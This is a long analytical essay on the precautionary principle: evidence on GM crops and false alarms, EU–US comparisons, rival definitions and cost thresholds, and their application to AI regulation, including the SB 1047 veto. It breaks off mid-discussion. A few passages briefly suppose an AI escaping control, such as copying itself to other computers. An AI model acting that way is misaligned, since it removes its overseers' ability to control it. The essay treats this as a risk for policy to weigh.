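Reviews in Europe and the United States have been reassuring about the health effects of genetically modified food. In 2010 the European Commission summarised 25 years of research it had funded and concluded that genetic modification is not in itself riskier than conventional plant breeding. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), from the US National Academies, found no substantiated evidence that food from these crops was less safe to eat. Its committee had an unusually good comparison because the United States and western Europe had disagreed about the technology.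 Americans had eaten modified food for twenty years and western Europeans had eaten very little, yet the committee saw no sign of this difference in their patterns of disease.

The same committee found that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a major problem for farmers. This problem appeared only after years of large-scale planting. Heavy use of a single herbicide can cause it even without genetic modification, and it wasn't the harm Europeans feared most.

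Estimates of what Europe lost depend on what people count. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2014), Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that, on average, adopting the crops raised yields by 22% and cut chemical pesticide use by 37%. The gains were larger in developing countries, so Europe's own farmers probably lost less than these averages suggest. People outside Europe may have lost more. In 2002, during a severe food shortage, Zambia refused modified maize as aid, citing health fears and concern for its exports to Europe.

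Safety evidence has not ended the argument over genetically modified crops. Since 2015, EU countries have been able to ban their cultivation for reasons other than safety, and more than half have done so. Some opponents object to patents on seeds or to a few companies controlling the food supply, concerns that feeding trials do not address.

### Counting the false alarms

Four cases can't show whether governments generally act too early or too late. Two research projects tried to find out from larger collections.

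The European Environment Agency, an EU body, published the first volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* in 2001. The volume described 14 hazards, including asbestos and overfishing, and drew 12 lessons, one of which was to respond to ignorance as well as to risk and uncertainty. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, a news report from the time, the agency asked its authors to judge each decision by the standards of its time rather than with hindsight. The agency also looked for examples of false alarms but found none it thought strong enough to include.

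The second volume, summarised in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), acknowledged this gap, and Hansen and Tickner tried to fill it in their chapter. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called an over-reaction. They confirmed a case only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later science had shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk.

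Only four cases passed:

| False alarm | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| Southern corn leaf blight | Had farmers plant extra maize in 1971, expecting a crop disease to return |
| Swine flu | Began vaccinating the whole population in 1976 |
| Saccharin | Required a cancer warning from 1977 |
| Food irradiation | Was slow to allow a method of killing germs in food |

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain. In another third or so, the science was still unsettled. The rest were mostly alarms that regulators never acted on, cases where critics had looked at only one of several risks, or trade-offs between one risk and another. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced".

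The count doesn't support that conclusion very well, because the 88 cases came largely from a few books by critics of regulation and are not a sample of precautionary rules. It measures how often those critics were right by Hansen and Tickner's standard, not how often precaution goes wrong.

The standard also puts the burden of proof on anyone who alleges a false alarm. If scientists are only 50% confident that a banned chemical is harmless, the ban doesn't count as a mistake, but the case doesn't show that the ban was right either. There are about 4 confirmed false alarms and 29 real risks, so roughly 1 in 8 of these settled cases was a false alarm, a higher share than 4 in 88. The evidence on some unsettled cases has also changed. Hansen and Tickner classed the link between mobile phones and brain tumours as unsettled, but in 2024 a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found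 no link.

*True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in Resources magazine of a book by the sociologist Allan Mazur, reports a very different ratio. Mazur examined 31 public controversies over health risks from 1948 to 1971, using a list that another researcher had published in 1977. Decades later, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, a false alarm rate of 42%. This rate covers all the warnings, not only those that led to regulation. Because the list was published when the truth about many of the warnings was still unclear, it is a fairer sample than a collection of only disasters or only scares.

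Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning would prove true. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved true more often than warnings from a campaign group or a government agent. The amount of press coverage made no difference. These are only tendencies, and Rachel Carson was an exception, since she was writing as a private citizen when she warned about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring*.

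The swine flu case shows that a decision can be sound even if the alarm proves false. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and until then new strains had always led to major epidemics. The vaccination programme had a budget of $135 million, while the 1968 pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented half of such a loss, or $1,950 million, the programme was worth its price as long as the probability of a pandemic was above 135/1,950, or about 7%. Officials had good reason to think it was.

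Their mistake was not seriously considering whether to make the vaccine and store it until the virus reappeared. One adviser had suggested this, but according to the minutes, his committee never really discussed it. The director of the government's Center for Disease Control thought distribution would take too long. So 40 million people were vaccinated, some of them died or fell seriously ill because of the injection, and no epidemic came. Storing the vaccine would have kept the decision open for a few more months, at the risk of a slower start to vaccination.

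### Is Europe really more cautious?

The dispute over genetically modified crops helped create the impression that Europeans regulate early and Americans wait for proof. The political scientist David Vogel qualified this view in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), arguing that the US was stricter until about 1990 and Europe afterwards.

Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, tested such claims on 100 risks drawn at random. They gathered every list of risks they could find in the research literature and merged the duplicates, which left 2,878 risks to draw from. For each risk, two researchers scored every year from 1970 to 2004 as +1 if Europe's rules were stricter, −1 if America's were, and 0 if they were equal or too hard to compare. For example, if America's rules were stricter in 20 of the 35 years and the two were equal in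 the rest, the risk's average score would be −20/35, or −0.57. The team then gave less weight to scores it was less sure of.

The results later formed part of a book, *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), which Wiener edited with three colleagues. Fabry and Garbasso (2014), in *The Reality of Precaution*, a summary of that book, list the scores. A few of them show the range:

| Risk | Weighted score | Stricter side |
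|---|---|---|
| Sake | −0.67 | US |
| Smoking | −0.51 | US |
| Food colouring | −0.33 | US |
| Commercial aircraft crashes | 0 | Neither |
| Genetic engineering | 0.29 | Europe |
| Drinking and driving | 0.83 | Europe |

Overall, the US was more cautious about 36 risks and Europe about 31. The two were equal on 21, and the researchers found no rules on the other 12. The average difference across all 100 was close to zero. Europe became slightly stricter after about 1990, but the weighted change between the first five years and the last five was only 0.06 points, equivalent to three risks in a hundred switching from stricter American rules to stricter European ones.

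In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (2013), Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues say that only 5% of the risks followed the full reversal that Vogel described. They think famous cases misled him. The article is partly a reply to Adam Burgess and Bill Durodié, who had complained in reviews of the team's book that it focused on details and missed the overall picture.

Hammitt and colleagues' method gives sake the same weight as air pollution. They acknowledge that the average would still come out near zero if Europe were stricter about the few risks that matter most and the US about many minor ones. They also compared rules as written, without checking whether anyone enforced them. Four of the 31 risks on which Europe was stricter are versions of biotechnology, each with the same score of 0.29, so the sample contains less independent evidence about new technologies than its size suggests.

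The individual cases are better evidence against a fixed European or American attitude. Fabry and Garbasso describe how Europe banned growth hormones in beef in the 1980s and kept the ban after losing a WTO case, even though the loss allowed the US to impose tariffs on about $100 million of trade a year. The US was more cautious about mad cow disease. It refused blood from anyone who had spent more than three months in Britain between 1980 and 1996, before any study had shown that blood could pass the disease between people. British doctors later found a few patients who had caught it that way.

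The US also banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs in 1978, when the damage to the ozone layer was still largely a theory. American use of the two main CFCs fell by about 45% between 1974 and 1985, while European use rose by 10%. It is hard to see how national character, the explanation Hofstede's scores might suggest, could have made Americans bold about maize but cautious about aerosol sprays.

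### What a collection of disasters leaves out

*Late Lessons* is useful for learning how officials come to ignore a good warning, but much less useful for deciding how many warnings to act on, because the agency chose most of its cases knowing that the harm had occurred.

Suppose scientists issue 1,000 early warnings, of which 100 are correct, and governments ignore half of each kind. They will have ignored 50 correct warnings and 450 mistaken ones. A historian who collects only the ignored warnings that came true will find 50 cases, and the government will look foolish in all of them. If only 10 of the 1,000 warnings had been correct, she would find 5 cases and could tell much the same story, so her collection can't show how often early warnings are correct. Likewise, a critic who collects only regulations that proved unnecessary can't show how often regulations are unnecessary.

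A simple count also treats all errors as equal. The regulator in the earlier example considers one missed danger as bad as 100 false alarms, so even Mazur's 42% would not deter her from acting on warnings. But she would want to know how much harm each false alarm does, and the historical record has the least evidence on this. Doctors can count lung cancer deaths, but nobody can know how many people would have benefited from a crop that a company never bred because it didn't expect permission to sell it. Mazur adds that a false alarm also does harm later, when people don't believe the regulators' next warning.

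Hansen and Tickner reply that precaution can also lead to better products, as it did with bacon. They are right, and these benefits are also easy to miss. But bacon processors already had a way to make a safer product and a reason to stay in business. A company facing an outright ban on its only product has fewer ways to make it safer and less reason to stay in business.

### When the doubt could be removed

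Research settled the main question within a few years in some of these cases and took decades in others. The table compares what researchers had to work with.

| Technology | Could they study it before most people encountered it? | How soon would harm appear? | What could they measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | No, about four in ten American adults already smoked | After decades | Lung cancer deaths among smokers and non-smokers |
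| Food additives | Partly, by feeding them to animals | After years or decades in people | Tumours in animals, which may not apply to people |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, in sealed laboratories | Often within days or weeks | Whether bacteria survived and whether animals became infected |
| Modified crops | Partly, in field trials | From one season to many years | Allergens, yields and effects on insects |

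Doubts about recombinant DNA arose under favorable conditions. Researchers could test a specific fear on a small scale, and a bad result would have harmed only some mice. The technology also spread slowly at first because few laboratories had the skills to use it, so rules were in place before most users took it up.

Tobacco had almost none of these advantages, but scientists still found the answer because the harm was easy to recognise and the effect was very large. According to the 1964 report, the average male smoker was nine to ten times as likely to develop lung cancer as a non-smoker. If smoking had raised the risk by only 10%, it could still have killed many people, and tobacco companies might be disputing the figure today.

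With food additives, tumours in rats were easy to see, but it was hard to tell what they meant for people. Researchers took about two decades to work out why saccharin caused tumours in rats and whether it would do the same in people. Under the Delaney Clause, the FDA had no reason to wait for that answer, because a tumour in an animal was enough to ban an additive.

Researchers could answer most of the health questions about genetically modified crops, partly because North America adopted them while Europe held back. The comparison worked because any harm from eating the crops would have been limited to the people who ate them. An engineered microbe that spread from person to person would have left no unexposed group to compare, and any harm would also have reached countries that had chosen caution.

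## What does the precautionary principle require, and does it work?

The precautionary principle, often summed up as "better safe than sorry", has more than twenty definitions, so two regulators could both follow it and make opposite decisions. The mildest versions only rule out using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, while the strictest forbid an activity until someone proves it is harmless. Critics tend to attack the strict versions and supporters tend to defend the mild ones, so they are often arguing about different rules.

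### Four versions

West Germany developed the precautionary principle in the 1970s in response to acid rain and pollution of the North Sea. In 1987, ministers from North Sea countries agreed that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before they had "absolutely clear scientific evidence" of a causal link.

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a government may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. A government can still refuse to act because a measure costs too much or wouldn't work. Principle 15 also does not specify who has to prove what.

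The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out a fuller version. Officials must first identify a possible harm and evaluate the science as completely as they can. If the size of the risk is still uncertain, they may act, but the measure must be proportionate and consistent with how they treat similar cases. They must also compare the advantages and disadvantages of acting with those of not acting, and review the measure as the science develops. Measures "must not aim at zero risk", and doing nothing may be the right answer. The Commission also counted funding research and warning the public as precautionary measures, so precaution need not restrict anyone.

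Under the Commission's guidelines, a restriction is subject to review but stays in place for as long as the evidence is incomplete and society considers the risk too high. If nobody does the research, the restriction could last indefinitely.

The strong version reverses the burden of proof. Its standard text comes from a 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which helped to convene the meeting, reprints the text in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The participants called for precaution whenever an activity "raises threats of harm", serious or not, and put the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". They didn't mention the costs of precaution or how strong the proponent's case has to be. But they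 did ask decision-makers to examine every alternative, including no action, so their statement is less rigid than its reputation suggests.

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, describes an even stronger version from 2002. Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, told a US Senate committee that governments should prevent risky activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Taken literally, this requires 100% certainty that no damage will occur. That is stricter than the criminal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt", which Kaivanto equates with a probability above 99% but below 100%.

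The regulator whose two advisers disagree would have to do something different under each version:

| Version | What the regulator has to do |
|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Not put off a cost-effective safeguard merely because her advisers disagree |
| European Commission, 2000 | Choose a measure in proportion to the danger, weigh the costs of acting and not acting, and review it later |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Take precautions and make the company argue for the release, by a standard she must choose herself |
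| Blackwelder, 2002 | Halt the release until evidence shows that no catastrophe will occur |

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects ranking precautionary principles by strength. It describes several precautions in navigation and argues that no scale of strength can compare them. That is a fair point about practices, since a lookout and a lifeboat aren't stronger and weaker forms of the same thing. But we can still compare written rules by who has to prove what, and that comparison matters a great deal to a company waiting to release a product.

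### When is a restriction worth its cost?

Rio and the Commission both allow for costs, so the simplest way to apply their versions is to compare the cost of a restriction with the harm it would prevent. Say the possible harm would cost 100 units, and a restriction that would certainly prevent it costs 2. If p is the probability of harm, allowing the technology has an expected cost of 100p, and restricting it costs 2 whatever happens. It is worth restricting when

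100p > 2, or p > 2%.

Suppose credible estimates of p range from 0.1% to 10%. The expected harm then ranges from 0.1, far less than the cost of the restriction, to 10, five times that cost. The rule gives no single answer, so the regulator faces the same difficulty as before.

Disagreement doesn't always cause this problem. Estimates from 0.01% to 1% are just as far apart in relative terms, but they all fall below the 2% threshold, so everyone should agree to allow the technology. If they ranged from 5% to 50%, everyone should agree to restrict it. Doubt about the probability affects the decision only when credible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Expert disagreement alone is therefore not an argument for waiting or for acting, because we also need to know what we would lose by restricting the technology.

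The rule depends on several assumptions, and changing them moves the threshold:

- The restriction works completely. If it prevented only half of the expected harm, the threshold would double to 4%.
- The restriction isn't dangerous itself. If it carried a 3% chance of some other harm costing 100, its expected cost would be 2 + 3 = 5, and the threshold would be 5%.
- One scale can measure everything. Someone who thinks that no economic gain could justify a single extinction can't put a finite number on the harm, and the calculation never starts.
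- The choice is between restricting now and never restricting. Waiting to learn more may be better than either.
- A small certain cost is no better or worse than a gamble with the same expected cost.

Many people would reject the last assumption, since they pay more for insurance than their expected losses. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends this attitude, which it calls risk-avoidance, as a better basis for precaution than ambiguity aversion. A risk-avoiding person gives bad outcomes extra weight even when she knows the odds. A common model squares the probability of the good outcome. If there is a 99% chance of no harm, she treats it as 0.99², or about 98%, and so acts as if the chance of harm were 2%. She therefore favors the restriction once the actual chance of harm reaches about 1%, rather than 2%.

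People with these two attitudes react differently to new evidence. Suppose further tests narrow the estimate from between 0.1% and 10% to a reliable 1.5%. A person whose caution came only from ambiguity aversion would now allow the technology, because she knows the odds and they are below 2%. A risk-avoiding person would still restrict it. If extinction deserves special caution even when we know its probability exactly, risk-avoidance explains why better than ambiguity aversion does.

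### Restrictions can do harm too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the most influential objection to strong precaution. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argues that every option in the relevant cases creates some risk to health or the environment. A rule that forbids anything risky therefore forbids the technology, its regulation, and every compromise in between. He rejects the strong principle because it leads "in no direction at all".

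Precautions can carry risks of their own. An untested drug may poison patients, but if a regulator demands ten more years of trials, other patients may die without it. A country that closes its nuclear plants may burn more coal. Kaivanto points out that some substitutes for CFCs turned out to be toxic to laboratory animals, and some cost many times as much, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. Phasing out CFCs may still have been right.

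Sunstein thinks the strong principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They count the harm a new technology might do but assume that doing without it is safe. The regulator faces the same problem with a foreign rival. If a halt leads the rival to release something equally dangerous, a rule against dangerous actions also forbids the halt.

In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, the legal scholar Noah Sachs (2011) defends the reversed burden of proof as a useful framework, partly because it requires firms to research the risks of what they sell. In practice, reversing the burden doesn't stop innovation. Many countries already treat drugs, pesticides and food additives as dangerous until their makers show otherwise, as the European Commission noted, and people still invent new ones.

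These systems work, though, because they require less than Blackwelder did. Drug regulators don't require medicines to be harmless, and they let companies give unapproved drugs to volunteers in trials to gather evidence. Without a similar exemption, a company would have to prove that its product was safe without being allowed to study it. The Commission accepted a reversed burden for particular products but refused to make it a general rule. That seems about right, since a reversed burden needs an achievable standard and a permitted way of trying to meet it.

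The philosopher Daniel Steel answers Sunstein's logic more directly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). He requires precautions to be proportionate, by which he means consistent and efficient. Consistency means that the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means that, among consistent precautions, we should prefer those with fewer costs and side effects.

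The rule "if science offers a plausible way for an activity to cause a catastrophe, prevent it" shows how consistency works. Steel applies this kind of rule to climate change. Scientists can explain how unchecked emissions might lead to catastrophe, but he finds no comparably plausible account of how a well-designed carbon tax would. The rule therefore supports the tax and doesn't also forbid it. If the only available precaution were to shut down every power station next week, the rule would count against that too, because people would freeze and starve.

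Steel's test refutes the claim that precaution must always contradict itself, but it doesn't guarantee that any precaution will pass. If it is plausible that halting one company's AI system would put a more reckless developer in the lead, and that this could end in catastrophe, the halt fails the test. The regulator would then need a different precaution, perhaps a limited release or an agreement with the rival's government. People who disagree about AI will probably also disagree about how plausible the danger from the rival is, and so about whether the halt passes.

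Sunstein's objection is decisive against any rule based on the risks of a technology without regard to the risks of restricting it. It does not apply to the Rio Declaration or the Commission's guidelines, which already require comparing the two. Sunstein has since defended a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

### Learning from mistakes

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies become safer mainly by trying things and correcting their mistakes. Nobody can foresee everything a technology will do, so a rule that requires proof of safety before use requires knowledge that people can gain only by using the technology. Blocking new technologies also leaves people with old ones, which are often worse. He added that economic growth protects people, because richer societies can afford better hospitals and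 sturdier buildings and so recover more easily when something unexpected goes wrong. He called this ability resilience and valued it more than foresight when dangers are hard to predict.

The Delaney Clause's effect on pesticides and the herbicide-resistant weeds both support his argument, since even very cautious laboratory work would not have revealed the weeds. But trial and error works only when people can notice errors quickly and survive them. With cigarettes, it took decades for anyone to recognize the harm.

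Most AI products meet these conditions reasonably well. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, customers complain and the company fixes it, so requiring proof of safety beforehand would mainly delay the fix. Trial and error works less well for a model that anyone can download, because millions of people may run into the same error at once, and it doesn't work at all for a permanent loss of control. Wildavsky's objection is therefore a strong argument against precaution for AI in general, but not for the few systems that might do irreversible harm. Even for those systems, it supports allowing small, contained trials, as biologists did with recombinant DNA.

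### Does a mere possibility justify anything?

Critics also argue that people can use the principle to justify almost any restriction by imagining a disaster. In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson discussed an extreme version, which requires us to prevent any activity that might lead to catastrophe, however unlikely. Almost any activity might, including the restriction itself, so this version would also require us to prevent the restriction.

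The threshold rule has a similar problem. If the harm is 100 billion units instead of 100 and the burden of the restriction is still 2, the threshold falls from 2% to 1 in 50 billion. No expert can distinguish a probability that small from zero, so whoever describes the largest disaster wins every argument without evidence. Such an argument is easy to make about AI, because human extinction would also prevent all the generations that might have followed, and anyone who counts those can make the harm as large as they like.

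Gardiner (2006), in *A core precautionary principle*, tries to prevent this by limiting when we may judge options by their worst cases. He adapts conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. We must lack reliable probabilities, face a worst outcome we could hardly accept, and care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The outcomes we consider must also be realistic, which excludes merely imagined disasters.

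The regulator's case meets only some of these conditions. Her advisers' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, so she hardly has reliable probabilities, and a catastrophe is unacceptable by definition. But it is doubtful that people care little about the gains, given how many Americans saw scientific progress as a good reason to build superhuman AI. A healthy person in a rich country might be content to do without the gains, but a person with an incurable disease might not, and Gardiner's argument wouldn't apply to her. It is also unsettled whether loss of control is realistic, since that is what people who see AI as a tool and people who see it as an agent disagree about.

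Steel deals with the problem by asking for a scientifically plausible mechanism. This standard falls between mere possibility and proof, and it gives the two sides something to investigate. For example, researchers can break down the claim that an AI system might copy itself to other computers into steps and check them one at a time.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb and colleagues, in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), restrict the principle to ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and that nobody can recover from. They recommend ordinary risk management for local harms, and they include nuclear power in that category because even a terrible accident affects a limited area. When ruin is possible, they say, it is a mistake to weigh the harms and benefits of each decision separately, because small risks accumulate. Suppose every release of an AI system carries a 1 in 1,000 chance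 of ruin. The regulator could approve every release under her 1% limit for each release, but the chance of getting through n releases without ruin is 0.999ⁿ. The chance that ruin has occurred is therefore about 10% after 100 releases and about 63% after 1,000.

This is a good reason to set limits for a series of decisions, but the numbers depend on each release carrying the same risk. If developers learned enough from each release to halve the risk of the next, the total over any number of releases would never exceed about 0.2%. If each new system is more powerful than the last, the risk may rise. The same arithmetic is also a reason against restriction when a technology could prevent some other kind of ruin, such as an engineered pandemic.

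Deciding what counts as ruinous is also difficult. Taleb and colleagues included genetically modified crops, arguing that they could spread and damage ecosystems worldwide. Twenty years of planting had produced resistant weeds but nothing close to ruin. Taleb and colleagues could correctly reply that twenty years without a disaster doesn't rule out a rare one, but they could say the same after forty years or a hundred. No evidence could then show that the principle no longer applies, which is the flaw that restricting it to ruin was meant to remove.

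So the charge succeeds against any version of the principle that requires no evidence of danger, including one that compares possible losses without limiting their size. The remedy is to require some evidence before the principle applies, as the Commission, Gardiner and Steel do in different ways, though none of them can say exactly how much. The principle is therefore useful for rejecting bad arguments, such as "nobody has proved the harm, so we needn't act", but much less useful for choosing between a ban, a limited release and a warning label.

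### The innovation principle

Opponents of precaution have proposed a rival "innovation principle", under which EU institutions should fully assess and address how any new policy would affect innovation. A group of European companies began promoting it in 2013. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, applied the idea to AI, arguing in 2019 that most innovations benefit society and pose only modest risks, so governments should generally make way for them and add safeguards where necessary.

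ITIF listed ten ways precaution undermines AI. Among other things, it makes development slower and more expensive, raises prices, gives consumers fewer options and weakens countries that compete with China. Several of the ten describe the same drawback in different words, since slower development more or less implies less innovation. More importantly, all ten are drawbacks of restricting AI, and they can't show that a restriction is a mistake unless we compare them with the probability and size of the harm it is meant to prevent. These drawbacks correspond to the 2 in the earlier example.

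ITIF's claim that most innovations pose modest risks may well be true, but it doesn't settle whether to restrict them, because "most" could mean 97 in 100 or 99 in 100. Suppose each harmful technology does harm costing 100, a restriction that prevents the harm costs 2 per technology, and nobody can tell which technologies are harmful. Restricting all of them is worthwhile if 3 in 100 are harmful, but not if only 1 in 100 is. A regulator would also want to know whether a frontier system resembles the average innovation, and ITIF wrote in 2019, when AI systems could do far less than they can now.

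ITIF also uses the strong definition of the precautionary principle, in which governments limit a technology until somebody proves it safe. But it counts policies as precautionary even if they only treat AI as too dangerous to leave without strict regulation, and many people who reject the Wingspread Statement would support some of those policies.

### Can the two principles be reconciled?

Kaivanto thinks the innovation principle and the precautionary principle can be combined, provided we keep to the weak version of each. Under the weak innovation principle, officials should count everything lost by blocking a useful technology. Under the weak precautionary principle, they should count everything lost by allowing a harmful one, and a full accounting includes both. The strong versions can't be combined, because supporters of each treat one kind of loss as infinitely bad. Kaivanto calls ITIF's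 version of the innovation principle a mirror image of the strictest precaution.

To combine the weak versions, he uses signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed to study problems such as how a radar operator decides whether a faint blip is an aircraft. A more sensitive operator catches more aircraft but also raises more false alarms, and the best setting depends on what each error costs. A regulator reading a safety test has the same problem. Let L be how many times more likely her test result is if the system is dangerous than if it is safe. She should restrict the system when

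L > [(1 − p) / p] × [extra cost of a false alarm / extra cost of a missed danger],

where p is the probability of danger before the test. In the earlier example, restricting a harmless technology costs 2 more than allowing it. Allowing a harmful one costs 100 instead of the 2 she would have paid to restrict it, so the extra cost is 98.

| Probability of danger before the test | Restrict if L is above |
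|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 20 |
| 2% | 1 |
| 10% | About 0.18 |

A person who starts with a 0.1% probability that a system is dangerous needs a test result about 20 times more likely from a dangerous system than a safe one before she restricts it. A person who starts at 10% will restrict the system unless the result is more than five times more likely from a safe one. A result ten times more likely from a dangerous system would make both more worried, but they would still disagree about what to do. If every test result is equally likely from safe and dangerous systems, L is always 1 and the formula reduces to the 2% threshold.

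When the expected costs are lopsided enough, hardly any test result would change the decision. Kaivanto identifies weak precaution with restricting at once in such cases, and the weak innovation principle with allowing at once. When the costs are less lopsided, he recommends waiting and monitoring. He also uses this to explain why societies become polarised. People who don't trust the scientists treat every test as uninformative, so they see no reason to wait for results. They judge by their own estimates of the costs, and one group demands a ban while the other demands no restrictions at all.

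The reconciliation is sound, but it settles less than it appears to, because hardly anyone objects in principle to counting both kinds of cost. ITIF and the activists at Wingspread disagreed about how large the costs and probabilities are, and Kaivanto accepts that interest groups would dispute every number in his formula.

Kaivanto's framework also works best for products with predictable harms, which need it least. He uses it to justify regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product with few users for a limited time while the regulator watches. In 2024 the UK's medicines regulator launched one for AI medical devices. It is possible to list the errors such a device might make and roughly how much harm each would do, but no one can do that for a general-purpose model, which people may use for almost anything, including crimes its developers never thought of. Kaivanto concludes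 that his argument for sandboxes doesn't extend to those models. The regulator could still put rough guesses into the formula, but she would leave out the harms that neither adviser has imagined.

### A duty under international law?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though scientists don't agree on how large that risk is. They base this obligation on both the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law that now covers any existential risk to humanity, and states' duty under human rights law to protect life.

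The principle's legal status is disputed. The European Commission called it a general principle of international law in 2000, but the Commission had an interest in saying so because it was defending Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef. In that dispute, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges had declined to decide whether it was one. The United States has long preferred the term precautionary "approach", which was used at Rio, partly because a court can enforce a principle. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope.

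They also set a very low trigger for regulation. They say that experts generally agree the risk of extinction isn't zero, but the same is true of many activities that nobody thinks states must regulate for that reason. The argument would be stronger if it required a plausible mechanism, as Steel does, and researchers who worry about AI could offer several. Human rights law may also support the other side. If AI could save many lives through better medicine, a state that blocked it would have to explain how that protects the right to life.

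Even if Druzin and colleagues are right about the law, a duty to reduce the risk wouldn't specify how a government must do so. One country could require safety tests and another could ban frontier development, and both could claim to comply. The duty would mainly affect a government that did nothing and cited uncertainty as the reason, a justification the Rio Declaration already rules out for the environment.

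### Preparing to regulate

In *Radical Optionality*, an essay published in April 2026, Winter and Bullock reject precaution for AI but propose something rather like it. They argue that strict rules could push development to countries with less oversight and delay AI's benefits, and that the principle gives little guidance about what to regulate because it starts from uncertainty about the risks. Instead, they want governments to build up their ability to regulate later. Companies would report on their most capable systems, employees could safely disclose dangers to officials, and governments would learn to test new models before release.

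Bullock (2026) describes the precautionary approach as restricting frontier models until developers can prove them safe, which is roughly Wingspread's version. But under the Commission's guidelines, a research programme counts as precaution, and so would most of what Winter and Bullock propose. By that definition, they disagree with people who want restrictions now rather than with precaution itself.

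Under the threshold rule, their plan might appeal to both of the regulator's advisers. Suppose these preparations cost only 0.01 instead of 2 and would prevent a fifth of the expected harm. They are then worth having when 20p > 0.01, or p > 0.05%, and even the optimist's estimate of 0.1% is above that threshold. The figures are invented, and it is hard to know whether better-informed officials would prevent a fifth of the harm, or any of it. Winter and Bullock say the burden on companies would be negligible, but mandatory testing could cost more than that.

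Advisers can also agree on the preparations but disagree about whether they are enough. On the same figures, the full restriction is better than the preparations whenever p is above about 2.5%. The adviser who puts p at 10% would therefore vote for the preparations but still think the regulator was leaving most of the danger in place.

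## Does evidence-based AI policy mean waiting for proof?

Evidence-based AI policy is the view that AI rules should rest on credible evidence of risks and of what reduces them, and should help produce that evidence. Hardly anyone objects to it stated this way, but some people use the phrase to argue that rules should wait until somebody demonstrates a harm. Others use it to argue for certain rules now, because without them nobody will learn how large the harm might be. People on these two sides came into conflict in California in 2024.

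### The fight over SB 1047

That summer the state legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. Developers would also have had to be able to switch off models under their control, and could not have released a model that carried an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophe.

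*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom in which the congresswoman Zoe Lofgren and several colleagues opposed a California AI bill. They wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties or create weapons, and objected to the bill's "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". But if evidence of mass casualties means casualties that have already happened, it could exist only after a catastrophe.

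Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, but he rejected that reading. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and also insisted that any Californian approach rest on "empirical evidence and science". So he wanted more evidence than he had, without waiting for a disaster to provide it, but he didn't specify how much.

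His main complaint, though, was that the bill picked out models by cost and computing power. He thought smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. That is also a forecast, and he cited no evidence for it. His complaint is a better argument for a different bill than for waiting. Wiener replied in a California State Senate press release that leading AI researchers had helped write the bill, and he rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis.

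Newsom then asked outside experts for an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, as quoted in Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). One of the three experts he chose was the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whom Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists among the bill's critics. Li said in a statement quoted by Courthouse News that governing AI well depends on scientific evidence.

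Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a stricter demand in December 2024. He argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand the "marginal risks" of AI, meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems.

### What counts as evidence?

Seventeen academics, led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and including Li, had published an article that autumn calling for AI policy based on science and evidence. They wanted a "high evidentiary standard" for the risks behind any "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues found the article's proposals too vague to act on. For example, it called for a taxonomy of risks when researchers had already published one. Casper and colleagues also pointed out that five of the seventeen had industry ties the article didn't disclose, among them a vice president at Meta and the co-founders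 of several AI companies.

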